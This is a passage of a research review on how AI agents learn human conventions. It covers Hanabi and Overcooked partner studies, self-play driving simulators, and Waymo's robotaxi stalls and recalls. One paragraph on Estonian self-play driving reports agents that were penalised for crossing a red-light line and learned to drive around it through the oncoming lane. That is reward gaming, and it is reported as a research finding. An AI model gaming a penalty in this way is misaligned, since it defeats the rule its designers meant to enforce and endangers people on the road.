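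Kantack first adjusted twelve weights to match 376 of his own decisions. The resulting clone chose the same move as he did 64% of the time. He then trained a second version to score well with the clone, and some of its weights changed in revealing ways:

| Event | Weight in the clone | Weight in the clone's partner |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a hint that singles out an unplayable card | 0 | −5 |
| Playing a card that a hint has singled out | 3 | 1.5 |
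| Discarding a card that isn't the last copy | 0.1 | 0.55 |

The new version avoided hints that a person might wrongly take as a signal to play, but it was less likely to treat the person's own hints as signals to play. In effect, it followed the convention more strictly when giving hints than when interpreting them. It also discarded more, which Kantack thinks left the person with fewer difficult discards to make.

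Cyclone started every game with no memory of earlier ones, so only the players could apply what they had learned in the first game to the second. They could tell the agents apart by labels such as "Agent A".

A later trial used records from many more players. For *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) recruited players through gaming forums, social media and advertisements. Two agents trained with human data scored higher than human experts when playing Hanabi with strangers. The researchers warn that this doesn't make the agents better players in general. Advanced players often prefer other variants of Hanabi and partners with whom they can discuss strategy. The training data also came from a site with a wider range of players than the experts were used to.

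### Similar scores, different opinions

In 2021, Siu and colleagues tested whether people like the agents they score well with. Most of the 29 participants considered themselves experienced players. After a practice game, each played three games with the rule-based SmartBot and three with an Other-Play agent, without knowing which was which. Other-Play is designed partly to work well with unfamiliar partners, so the researchers expected people to prefer it and to score higher with it.

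Scores with SmartBot and the Other-Play agent did not differ significantly, but people preferred SmartBot on seven of the eight questions that compared the agents directly. They trusted and understood it more, and found it more reliable. Opinions were split only on which agent demanded more mental effort. Comments suggested that the Other-Play agent sometimes felt like less work because people had given up on cooperating with it. One player complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

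Three participants scored 24 out of 25 in at least one game with the Other-Play agent, but all three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. One of them scored a total of 70 points over three games with Other-Play and only 35 with SmartBot.

Novices rated the two agents about equally, while experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than SmartBot. Experienced players may have had firmer expectations about what a hint should mean, and so been more frustrated when Other-Play didn't meet them. Players who rated themselves as more experienced also tended to score higher with SmartBot, but not detectably higher with Other-Play.

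Scores rose between the first set of three games and the second. Siu and colleagues interpret this as people adapting their play. The rise doesn't show how much participants had learned about a particular agent, because they changed partners between the sets and were also getting used to the game.

### Eight agents and 241 people

In a much larger study, the same group tried to work out what people want from a partner. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based agents (SmartBot, HolmesBot and one that moved at random) and five learned ones (Other-Play, Any-Play, and off-belief agents of levels 1, 2 and 4).

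Each of the 241 participants played four games with one agent and then four with another. The researchers assigned the agents at random and didn't identify them. They treated the first game with each agent as practice and analysed the other three. Participants received $5 plus a dollar for each point of their average score.

Off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings for teamwork, which shows that people can prefer a learned partner to a rule-based one. Other-Play and Any-Play agents scored highest on average with agents trained by other methods, but people scored lower with them than with off-belief agents and rated them lower.

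SmartBot and Other-Play received similar ratings this time. Siu and colleagues consider this broadly in line with their earlier work, but it looks more like a weaker version of the 2021 result. The difference in participants' experience could explain why it was weaker. In the first study, mainly experienced players disliked Other-Play, and in this one only 93 of the 241 participants rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or more out of 7.

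Participants rated their agreement with "The bot is predictable" after playing with each agent, and at the end they said which of their two bots was more predictable. Siu and colleagues report these answers only as part of combined scores. The teamwork rating, on a scale of 0 to 35, adds the predictability answer to five others about teamwork, trust, mutual understanding and future performance. The study shows which agents people rated highly overall, but not which ones they found predictable.

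### What foretold people's preferences

Siu and colleagues also had the agents play with one another and checked which measures of an agent's play correlated with higher teamwork ratings from people. The table gives most of the correlations, which exclude the random agent. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Measure of the agent | Correlation with teamwork rating |
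|---|---|
| How strongly each move depends on the partner's previous move | 0.33 (curved relationship) |
| Variety of its moves | 0.30 |
| Variety of its combinations of move and reply | 0.23 |
| Average score with other runs of the same training method | 0.23 |
| Score in the games with people | 0.20 |
| How often it discards a card it knows is playable | −0.20 |
| Average score with a copy | 0.17 |
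| How often it plays a card it knows is playable | 0.17 |
| Average score with agents from other methods | 0.05 (not significant) |

The score that people achieved with an agent accounted for only about 4% of the variation in their ratings (0.20 squared). The variety of the agent's moves accounted for about 9%. Siu and colleagues measured variety by entropy,

*H* = −Σₓ *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*),

where *p*(*x*) is how often the agent makes move *x*. An agent that discarded on every turn would have an entropy of zero and be perfectly easy to forecast, but it would be a hopeless partner. Hanabi players need an agent whose moves vary with the situation in a way they can follow. Siu and colleagues suggest that people might want a much more repetitive partner in a task such as manufacturing.

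People gave the highest ratings to agents whose moves depended moderately on the partner's previous move (the first measure in the table). Any-Play's and HolmesBot's moves depended on it the most. Siu and colleagues think such agents may coordinate over single turns in ways that people can't understand.

These correlations are based on only seven agents, excluding the random agent, with one value per measure for each. The measures also overlap heavily, so we can't tell from the data which of them influenced people. Siu and colleagues calculate that discarding known playable cards 1 percentage point more often goes with a 9-point drop in the teamwork rating. But the seven agents did this on at most 0.5% of their turns, so a 1-point increase is well outside the observed range.

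People's presses of a button labelled "Partner's Last Move was Questionable" show more directly what bothered them. In 43% of the presses that followed a played card, the agent had known that the card was unplayable. In 13% of those that followed a discard, it had known that the card was playable. Such moves are rare when the agents play with one another. These blunders break no special convention, and anyone who knows the rules can see that a better move was available.

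### Human, rule-based and learned partners

One recent Hanabi study does report predictability separately. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues developed two questionnaires and tried them on 94 students. Each student played two games with another person, two with Piers (a rule-based agent derived from human play) and two with Rainbow (a learned agent that had trained by playing with Piers).

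The students didn't know during the games whether their partner was human. They found out before filling in the questionnaires, where they rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 6.

| Statement about the partner or the player | Human | Piers | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was predictable how the partner would react | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| The partner made clear what it wanted to achieve | 3.8 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
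| The partner was dependable | 4.4 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| The partner and I were a team | 4.5 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| I supported the partner | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 |

Piers matched the human partners on predictability, while Rainbow did far worse. Learning that a partner was a machine could have affected how the students compared it with a person, but that can't easily explain the gap between Piers and Rainbow, since both were machines.

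The human score of 3.7 is only just above the middle of the scale, which is 3.5. Two games with a stranger apparently don't make even a person seem very predictable, so 3.7 is a modest standard for an AI partner.

Rainbow doesn't represent learned agents well. Attig and colleagues note that agents trained with a single partner usually do badly with others. Attig and colleagues don't report game scores, so students may have called Rainbow unpredictable partly because it made more mistakes. Off-belief agents, which also learned by trial and error, did well in Siu and colleagues' larger study. How an agent was trained seems to matter more than whether its behaviour is learned or written by hand.

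The students rated their own support for the partner at about 5 in every case. They evidently didn't blame themselves when cooperation went badly, so asking people how much they adapted may not show who actually did.

### Chatbots as partners

Attig and colleagues also tried their questionnaires on 182 people who used a chatbot based on GPT-4o Mini to check facts in encyclopedia articles. Each person did three tasks with each of four versions of the chatbot. One version only helped to correct the facts, and another also added sources. A third simplified the text as well, which the user hadn't asked for, and a fourth failed to help with the facts.

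People who rated a version as more transparent, understandable and predictable also rated it as more cooperative, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.74. The same people gave both sets of ratings in the same session, which may have raised the correlations. The task also had no convention for the partners to settle on.

Jones and colleagues' picture-naming experiment tests shared conventions more directly, and people did clearly worse in it with GPT-5 than with each other. A chatbot that seems cooperative in an ordinary writing task could still be a poor partner when both sides have to agree on new names.

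### Who adapts in the kitchen

*CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), which presents software for running experiments with people and AI agents, compares pairs of people playing Overcooked with pairs made up of a person and a trained agent. Pairs of people delivered more dishes as they played more rounds. The mixed pairs delivered about the same number throughout, but the people in them gradually took over more of the deliveries and left more of the work with onions to the agent.

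People were changing their role, but the team didn't gain from it, so the total didn't show that they were adapting. They may have enjoyed deliveries more, or found the agent easier to work around while making them.

Many Overcooked trials are too short to show changes like this. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, each participant played two 40-second rounds with each agent. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025), 40 people each played six rounds, with a different agent in each. These designs work well for testing first encounters, but they give people little time to learn an agent's habits.

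### Varying the partner and the kitchen together

Population training usually gives an agent many partners in one kitchen. In 2025, Jha and colleagues did the opposite and trained self-play agents in many kitchens, which helped them work with people. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, combine the two approaches in a method called Cross-Environment Co-Play, or CECP:

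1. **Train the partners.** This works as in Fictitious Co-Play, except that the agents practise in a large range of automatically generated kitchens.
2. **Train the final agent.** It plays with partners from this population in the same range of kitchens.
3. **Make it predict.** During the second stage, the agent also has to predict what the kitchen will look like after its next action. It can't do this well without guessing what its partner will do.

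The training maximises

*J* = E<sub>*m*∼M, π′∼P</sub> [ *S*(π, π′; *m*) ] − λ*L*<sub>pred</sub>.

*S* is the expected score of the agent π with partner π′ in kitchen *m*, averaged over the kitchens M and the population P. *L*<sub>pred</sub> is the prediction error, and λ is its weight.

Zhang and colleagues first tried the method in a simple game in which two agents have to meet at one of two goals. Self-play and Fictitious Co-Play failed when the goals moved to new places. Jha and colleagues' method worked when the goals moved but did worse with new partners. When both the goal locations and the partners were new, it scored about half as much as CECP.

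The human trial had 73 participants, aged 19 to 72, recruited online. After a tutorial, each was assigned to one of two kitchens, Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring, and played one game with each of six kinds of agent in random order. CECP had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the other agents had trained specifically for them. Its average score was still significantly higher than that of every other agent. People also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

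It isn't obvious which part of the method explains CECP's results. CECP's partners weren't unusually varied. Their average score for how differently they act in the same situation was 0.30, compared with 0.43 for the partners used in the *Diverse Conventions* method. Training in many kitchens may have helped CECP cope with the odd situations that people create, which Gessler and colleagues found to be a problem in both of the test kitchens. But Jha and colleagues' agents also trained in many kitchens, and they did worse with people. CECP's scores with machine partners fell when Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction task, so predicting seems to help.

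CECP also adapts within a game, at least with machine partners. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the upper pot holds two onions and the nearer pot holds one. With a well-trained partner, the agent tends to put its onion in the nearer pot, apparently leaving the partner to add the rest. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to walk to the upper pot and complete the soup there.

This is sensible teamwork, but it could make the agent harder to predict. In the same kitchen, the agent acts differently depending on its estimate of its partner's skill, which a person can't see. With human partners, that estimate only loosely matched how much Overcooked experience they reported.

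Zhang and colleagues measured how well the agent predicted people's moves, but they didn't ask people to predict the agent. They used the agent's picture of the next moment to work out where it expected the person to move. These predictions were right more often than chance, and they were more accurate in higher-scoring games.

### Impressions and forecasts

The questionnaires in these trials ask about several different things:

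| Trial | Games with each agent | Statement or question closest to predictability |
|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues, 2021 | 3 | Which agent was more reliable? |
| Siu and colleagues, 2025 | 4 | Which bot was more predictable? |
| Attig and colleagues, 2026 | 2 | It was predictable how the agent would react |
| *Diverse Conventions*, 2023 | 2 short rounds | The AI was consistent in its actions |
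| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 1 | The agent was consistent in its actions |

Consistency isn't enough to make a partner predictable. An agent that always used a colour hint to mean "discard" would be consistent, but a newcomer would guess wrong until they worked out the rule. Reliability differs from both because it also covers whether the partner plays well.

Siu and colleagues' 2021 paper also draws on a distinction from research on robot movement. A *predictable* action matches what people expect, while a *legible* action reveals what the robot is trying to do. For example, a robot arm reaching for one of two cups might swing wide to make its target obvious early, although people would expect a straight path. Hanabi players need their partner to be legible when they interpret a hint, and predictable when they decide whether they can leave a job to that partner.

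In the two trials by Siu and colleagues, and in those by Attig and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, people gave their impressions afterwards but were not asked to predict the agent's next move. The button for questionable moves comes closer to measuring prediction because people could press it during play, but it records whether they disapproved of a move, not whether they failed to foresee it.

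Records of play are better evidence than questionnaires for one kind of forecast. In the 2017 Hanabi games, people could usually rely on a hint from Full or Intentional as a signal to play, but much less on a hint from Outer.

Designers can also show people a forecast of what the AI will do, so that they don't have to predict it themselves. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* uses arrows to show several of an AI cook's likely next steps. Two arrows to the right and one up, for instance, may mean that the cook is heading for a particular pot. Neither cook can move if both try to enter the same square, so a correct forecast could prevent a jam. The person needs to know less about the AI cook's habits, but the arrows help only if the program that draws them has learned those habits correctly.

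## Driving studies in simulation

Drivers have to predict what other cars will do, and written law helps only partly. New York's driver's manual says that when two cars stop at a junction at the same time and at right angles, the driver on the left must yield to the driver on the right. In *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked 50 New York drivers how they decide whether to yield. Forty-six mentioned who arrived first, 36 mentioned which way the other car was turning, and 30 mentioned its speed. Only four mentioned the rule about yielding to the right. Most of the 50 believed that a car going straight has priority over one that is turning.

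An automated car that followed the manual could therefore turn left in front of a New Yorker who was going straight and expected it to wait. Other customs, such as how large a gap means another driver may pull in, aren't in the manual and also vary from place to place. Yang and colleagues cite research on "social accidents", in which drivers from different groups crash because they interpret the same situation differently.

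Researchers have tried to teach AI systems driving conventions either by adding some recorded human driving to self-play or by using self-play alone on a very large scale.

### Choosing between left and right

*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) uses a small traffic game in which ten agents move around a grid. An agent gains 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 5 for hitting another agent. In 20 separate runs of self-play, some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right. An agent from one kind of group did badly when it was moved to the other.

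Lerer and Peysakhovich then gave the training program a few observations of the group that the agent was going to join. Each agent's training maximises

*J*ᵢ(π) + λ Σ<sub>(*s*, *a*) ∈ *D*ᵢ</sub> log πᵢ(*a* | *s*).

*J*ᵢ(π) is agent *i*'s expected reward in self-play. *D*ᵢ is the set of observations, each pairing a situation *s* with the action *a* that a group member took in it. The second term is higher when the agent is likely to take the same actions, and λ sets the term's weight.

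Twenty observations, two for each of the ten agents, were enough for the newcomer to drive on the correct side of the road, though far too few to teach an agent to drive by copying alone. The newcomer learned to drive through self-play, which also narrowed the possible conventions to two, so it needed the observations only to choose between them.

The same method can help agents learn conventions that they miss in self-play alone. In a hunting game, two agents could each collect plants worth 1 point or catch a stag together for 5 points each. Agents trained only by ordinary self-play never learned to hunt together, because hunting earns no points until the partner has learned it too. Agents that also trained on observations of hunters often learned to hunt. Human data might also help with conventions like the Hanabi finesse, which agents trained with off-belief learning did not find.

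The method assumes that the group has already settled on a stable convention, but human drivers in one city may not all follow the same custom. The groups in these tests were other trained agents.

### A penalty for unfamiliar driving

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, applied a similar idea to real roads. They used nine-second traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. First they trained a model, τ, to copy 30 minutes of driving. Then they trained a new agent, π, by self-play. It earned a reward for reaching its goal and, like the Hanabi proxies, paid a penalty for departing from the copied habits:

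*D*(τ ‖ π) = Σₐ τ(*a*) log [τ(*a*) / π(*a*)].

Here τ(*a*) and π(*a*) are the probabilities that the copied model and the new agent give to action *a*. Suppose the copied model slows down 90% of the time at a junction and keeps going 10% of the time. The penalty is 0 for an agent that does the same, 0.37 for one that slows down half the time, and 1.76 for one that slows down 10% of the time.

The penalty matters most when several actions would serve the agent equally well. When copying would cause a failure, the reward can outweigh the penalty. This correction was needed because replaying the recorded actions in the simulator took cars off the road more than 12% of the time, compared with only 2–4% for the trained agents.

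The table shows how often agents collided in 10,000 scenes they hadn't trained on. In the last column, all the other cars repeat their recorded movements.

| Training | Collisions with copies | Collisions with replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Copying alone | 14.1% | 14.4% |
| Self-play alone | 8.9% | 27.3% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 6.4% | 14.7% |

Self-play agents collided three times as often when the other cars behaved like people as when the other cars were copies of the agent. Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggest that agents surrounded by copies may drive closer together than human reaction times allow. An agent trained with a penalty for departing from a model that copied human driving collided about as often as that model, but reached its goal in 76% of the replayed scenes, compared with 44% for the model. The agent also drove more like a person with the penalty than without it.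 On the training scenes, its average distance from the recorded human path fell from 1.32 to 0.54, while the share of goals it reached fell by about 1 percentage point.

Two years later, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues repeated the experiment with a much faster simulator and the equivalent of about 63 years of self-play (*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, 2026). They distinguished collisions that the agent caused from those in which a replayed car drove into it.

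| Training | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human data | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Copying alone, 52 days of data | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

Adding half an hour of data to self-play cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. But agents trained with this data left the road more often, so their overall success rate barely changed (96.8%, compared with 96.7%). Their driving style changed more. They kept longer following distances, cut in less, yielded more at junctions and took an average of 6.4 seconds to finish a scene instead of 3.8. Of the collisions they caused, 2% exceeded the 15 mph threshold for serious injury risk, compared with 23% for self-play alone. In the 200 hardest scenes, their at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and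 2.8%.

Both studies copied only the car that made the recordings, because its path was measured most accurately. A company's test car may drive differently from other cars, so the agents may have learned unusually careful habits. *SPACeR* (2025) instead uses a much larger model of recorded traffic as its reference.

### Self-play without human data

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving agent without human driving data. Training in their simulator, Gigaflow, covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took under ten days on one machine with eight graphics chips.

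A single neural network controls every road user, but each gets a random size, destination and set of preferences. Some put a high priority on avoiding collisions, others are likely to run red lights, and a few are willing to drive against the traffic. Agents can't see each other's preferences. Up to 5% of agents sometimes fail to notice other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake for no reason. An agent therefore can't rely on others to cooperate as exact copies would.

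The trained agents learned to take turns where lanes merge and to get through crowded roundabouts and junctions that have no traffic signals. When every agent was set to put safety first, they averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. That figure measures how well the agents drove with one another, since they met only other agents using the same neural network.

Gigaflow also beat specialised programs on three established driving tests. On the one based on Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five to be both avoidable and the agent's fault. But the other cars in these tests didn't drive as people do. On the Waymo test, they followed the recorded paths of human drivers, but a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model set their speed, accelerating each car towards a desired speed unless it got too close to the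 car ahead.

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* that such a test may demand little. A simple program that keeps to its lane and checks for collisions does well on nuPlan Val14, one of the tests that Gigaflow won. They therefore picked 1,000 scenes with many interactions and tested driving programs in cross-play, pairing them with several kinds of traffic. A score of 100 is perfect, and a scene scores 0 if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal.

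| Traffic | Self-play driver | Driver trained by copying |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by self-play | 59.5 | 33.3 |
| Trained by copying | 48.5 | 36.2 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 46.7 | 27.7 |
| Replayed human recordings | 38.8 | 37.7 |

The self-play driver scored about a third lower in traffic made up of recorded human drivers than in traffic made up of self-play agents, while the copying driver scored slightly higher with the recordings. Part of the self-play driver's drop may be because recordings can't react. It still outscored the copying driver in every kind of traffic, though only narrowly with the recordings. The self-play driver had a much simpler reward than Gigaflow's agents, so its results don't show how Gigaflow would have done.

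### Which customs emerge without examples

Pal, Philion and colleagues reported in *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments* (2020) that seven familiar driving behaviours, including obeying signals and following lanes, emerged when agents learned to drive quickly without colliding. Imperfect perception and dense traffic were the most important conditions. Customs like these have a practical basis, since cars in lanes get in each other's way less in any country.

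Keeping right has no such advantage over keeping left. Gigaflow's map gives each lane a direction and its reward favours following that direction, so the agents did not have to discover which side to use. Lerer and Peysakhovich's game had no marked direction, and the side the agents chose varied between runs.

A study from Estonia helps to place the other rules. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained agents on a detailed map of the city of Tartu and then staged situations to see which traffic rules they followed:

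- **Turning lanes.** In 128 scenes, the car started in the wrong lane for its turn. It changed lanes first in all but one of them.
- **Priority at junctions.** In 63 scenes, a car on a side road with a stop line met a car on the main road. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. When the researchers hid the stop lines, the result changed in only one scene.
- **Crosswalks.** The car stopped for a waiting pedestrian 39% of the time. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it usually drove behind them, and 15% of the time it drove in front.

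The agents coordinated at junctions without using the rule that people use. The stop line gets its meaning from an agreement among human drivers, and nothing in the training rewarded the agents for respecting it. If the agents behaved this way in real traffic, a human driver on the main road would expect to go first and would be wrong much of the time.

Rewards can supply a missing rule, but agents may follow it too literally. Sisask and colleagues penalised cars for crossing the line at a red light, and some learned to drive around the line in the oncoming lane. Their networks were about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's, and they expect more training to help with some failures. A larger network would still need an incentive to stop at the line.

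A driving agent can learn a surprising amount of local custom from a map. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) took an agent that had learned to copy Boston drivers and moved it to simulated Singapore, where traffic keeps left. It reached its goal 42% of the time. They then trained it by self-play on Singapore's map, with local speed limits and traffic density and a penalty for abandoning its Boston habits unnecessarily. Its success rate rose to over 90%, without any recordings of Singapore drivers. An arbitrary convention is therefore easy to teach if someone has written it down. Maps don't show how large a gap drivers treat as an invitation to pull in, though the agent may learn part of this from the traffic density.

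Customs between drivers and pedestrians are harder to study this way. In Gigaflow, a pedestrian moves like a very small vehicle. *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together but gives each type its own rewards, goals and way of moving.

### What realism scores measure

The best-known test of whether simulated traffic resembles real traffic is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. A program receives the first 1.1 seconds of a recorded scene and simulates the next 8 seconds. It produces 32 versions of the scene with up to 128 road users, according to *ECoSim* (2026). The benchmark compares nine features of the simulations with the recording, such as speed, distance to the nearest object and distance to the edge of the road. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the recorded events would have been likely given the simulated ones.

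Cornelisse and colleagues' self-play agents scored 0.680 without human data and 0.725 with 30 minutes of it. The model trained only by copying scored 0.755 but caused more collisions than the self-play agents trained with human data. SUMO, a traffic simulator based on hand-written rules, scored 0.653 in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025), and Gigaflow scored 0.62. Scores from different studies may not be strictly comparable.

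Realistic driving differs from predictable driving. If people at a junction go first 60% of the time and wait 40%, a simulator should reproduce both. A car that always waited would lose realism points whenever the recorded driver had gone, even if everyone nearby found it easy to predict. The score also summarises general movement patterns, so it can hide a misunderstanding about who goes first. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) notes that the official test evaluates only selected road users, and adds checks for abnormal behaviour among all moving road users.

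### People in a virtual-reality simulator

Yang and colleagues put human drivers into the test. Their 50 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and drove with a steering wheel and pedals through junctions where both roads had yield signs. The automated car adjusted its speed to arrive at about the same time as the participant. It then behaved in one of three ways:

- **Responsive:** a neural network trained on encounters between pairs of human drivers decided whether to go. If the answer was no, the car kept slowing down and checked again.
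- **Yielding:** the car slowed to a crawl, whatever the participant did, and drove on once it reached the junction.
- **Never yielding:** the car drove straight through.

Each participant met all three cars in four kinds of encounter and rated each one afterwards. Participants rated the responsive car as the most familiar, at an average of 8.3 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the yielding car and 7.4 for the one that never yielded. The next table shows how the other ratings differed from those for the responsive car, in points on the questionnaire's scale.

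| Car | Hesitance | Relaxation | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding | +0.39 | −0.55 | +0.49 |
| Never yielding | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.90 | +0.78 |

People felt most relaxed with the responsive car, but they didn't hesitate more with the car that never yielded. Twenty participants called that car aggressive and 15 called it reckless, but one said its firmness made it easy to know what to do. One participant found it very stressful but still gave it 10 out of 10 for familiarity, because it resembled drivers they had met before.

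The yielding car was the one that confused participants, who couldn't tell whether it was waiting for them or about to creep through. Because it never made a clear stop, its poor ratings are weak evidence about a car that stops and plainly waits. The questionnaire also had no questions that required participants to predict a move. The simulator recorded steering, braking and head movements, which could show when drivers decided, but Yang and colleagues left that analysis for a later paper.

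### Drivers who know the car is automated

Yang and colleagues told all participants that they would meet automated cars. The study therefore can't show whether people would have treated the same movements differently if they had thought a person was driving. Testing that would require showing two groups the same behaviour and telling only one that the car was automated.

People may well adjust their driving to what they believe about an automated car. A driver who learned that automated cars always give way might start pulling out in front of them, and one who found them unpredictable might hang back. Yang and colleagues cite 2016 experiments by Sadigh and colleagues in which an automated car planned its moves based on how they would likely affect a human driver, and this changed how people drove in a simple simulator.

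Recorded traffic can't adapt in this way. A replayed driver keeps going even if the automated car has stopped in the road. Simulated traffic that reacts follows rules or habits fixed before the test. A person driving in virtual reality can adapt, but has only a dozen encounters in which to do so and risks no injury. One of Yang and colleagues' participants had already learned to go first around Waymo's cars in San Francisco, after stand-offs of up to 30 seconds in which neither car moved.

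## Driverless cars among human drivers on public roads

People who share a city with driverless taxis, or robotaxis, have months to learn how the cars behave, while participants in a virtual-reality study had a dozen encounters. Most of the public evidence is about Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. This evidence comes from company statements, public hearings, crash reports and bystanders' videos, which show what happened in real traffic but often not why.

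### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. When the lights are out, drivers by convention treat a junction as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then goes in order of arrival.

Waymo had programmed its cars to do the same. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the company's account of the outage, *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But a car sometimes sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm its choice before it went. The outage produced so many requests that they backed up, and cars waited at junctions for an answer.

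Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that Waymo's data show nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. A company spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 robotaxis entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so some must have stalled more than once. Some summaries mistakenly count the stoppages as separate cars.

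That is about one long stoppage for every four or five dark signals crossed. The ratio is imprecise because some cars may have stalled away from dark signals, and a car that stalled and later crossed would count in both figures. Still, it suggests that cars stalled often enough that other drivers had to allow for it at every junction.

A four-way stop works only if each driver goes when their turn comes. When a car stops correctly but doesn't go on its turn, the other drivers have to guess whether it is about to move. Fortune reported that some Waymos stopped in the middle of the junction and other cars had to swerve around them. The Waymos had the right rule but didn't always act on it soon enough for other drivers to rely on them.

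### Why the requests piled up

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that the cars operated well early in the blackout. As it continued into the evening, more of them sent requests for help, and responses took longer. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, based in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

The number of junctions alone doesn't explain the backlog. Even if all 7,000 crossings had required a check, each assistant would have handled only about nine an hour over eleven hours. Perhaps only some of the assistants were on duty, the requests came in bursts, or each one took a long time.

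Another possibility is that a badly managed queue made the delays spiral, as Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so certain cars had to move first. That is hard to arrange if the system treats every car as independent.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The distinction matters for fixing the problem, but other drivers at the junction can see only that the car isn't moving. The company had also chosen to have its cars request confirmation from staff, so their driving depended on how quickly staff could reply.

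A human driver who is unsure at a dark junction holds up traffic only there. Waymo's cars shared the same software and pool of assistants, so a shortage of assistants affected cars across the city at once.

According to the SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, people had to retrieve Waymos by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, including one with a 53-minute hold.

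### The fix

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they worked in smaller outages. Its first change was to give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. By the March hearing, the company could also send a message to the whole fleet during an outage. According to Wang, Jain said that cars receiving the message wouldn't need to contact remote assistants at these junctions.

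This should remove the delay by letting Waymo make the decision once for all its cars. But a mistaken message could also affect them all, so the company needs to be sure that the four-way-stop rule applies.

Outsiders can't easily judge how much spare capacity Waymo now has for other emergencies. At the hearing, its representatives declined to disclose how many cars it had per remote assistant or how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic, according to the SFCTA.

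### When police direct traffic

The four-way-stop rule doesn't always apply when the lights fail. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, and a driver who sees an officer's raised palm should wait even if it would otherwise be their turn.

In November 2026, Waymo recalled its entire fleet of 4,488 cars because they might not stay stopped when police signalled them to, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo issued a second recall because its cars had been entering closed freeway lanes. This happened eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November. None of these incidents caused a collision or an injury.

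A driver can sometimes work out an unfamiliar convention on the spot. To clear debris from a freeway, the California Highway Patrol may use a "traffic break", in which patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across the lanes to hold everyone back. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by this after moving to California, but slowing down and staying behind the police anyway. An officer would have little reason to weave like that except to hold back traffic.

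On 6 November 2026, a Waymo came up behind a traffic break on Interstate 280, south of San Francisco. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a video in which the car edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. Officers closed the gap, and the car moved back into line.

The video doesn't show why the car tried to pass, but its behaviour resembles grounded play in Hanabi. Taken literally, the scene was some slow vehicles with a gap beside them. The patrol cars' movements meant "stay behind us", and the human drivers in the video stayed behind them.

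Five days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, mainly because the company's cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. A spokesperson told KQED that the traffic break had also contributed (*'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*). Entering a marked construction zone breaks an explicit rule, so the ban isn't mainly evidence about unwritten conventions.

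### Standoffs between robotaxis

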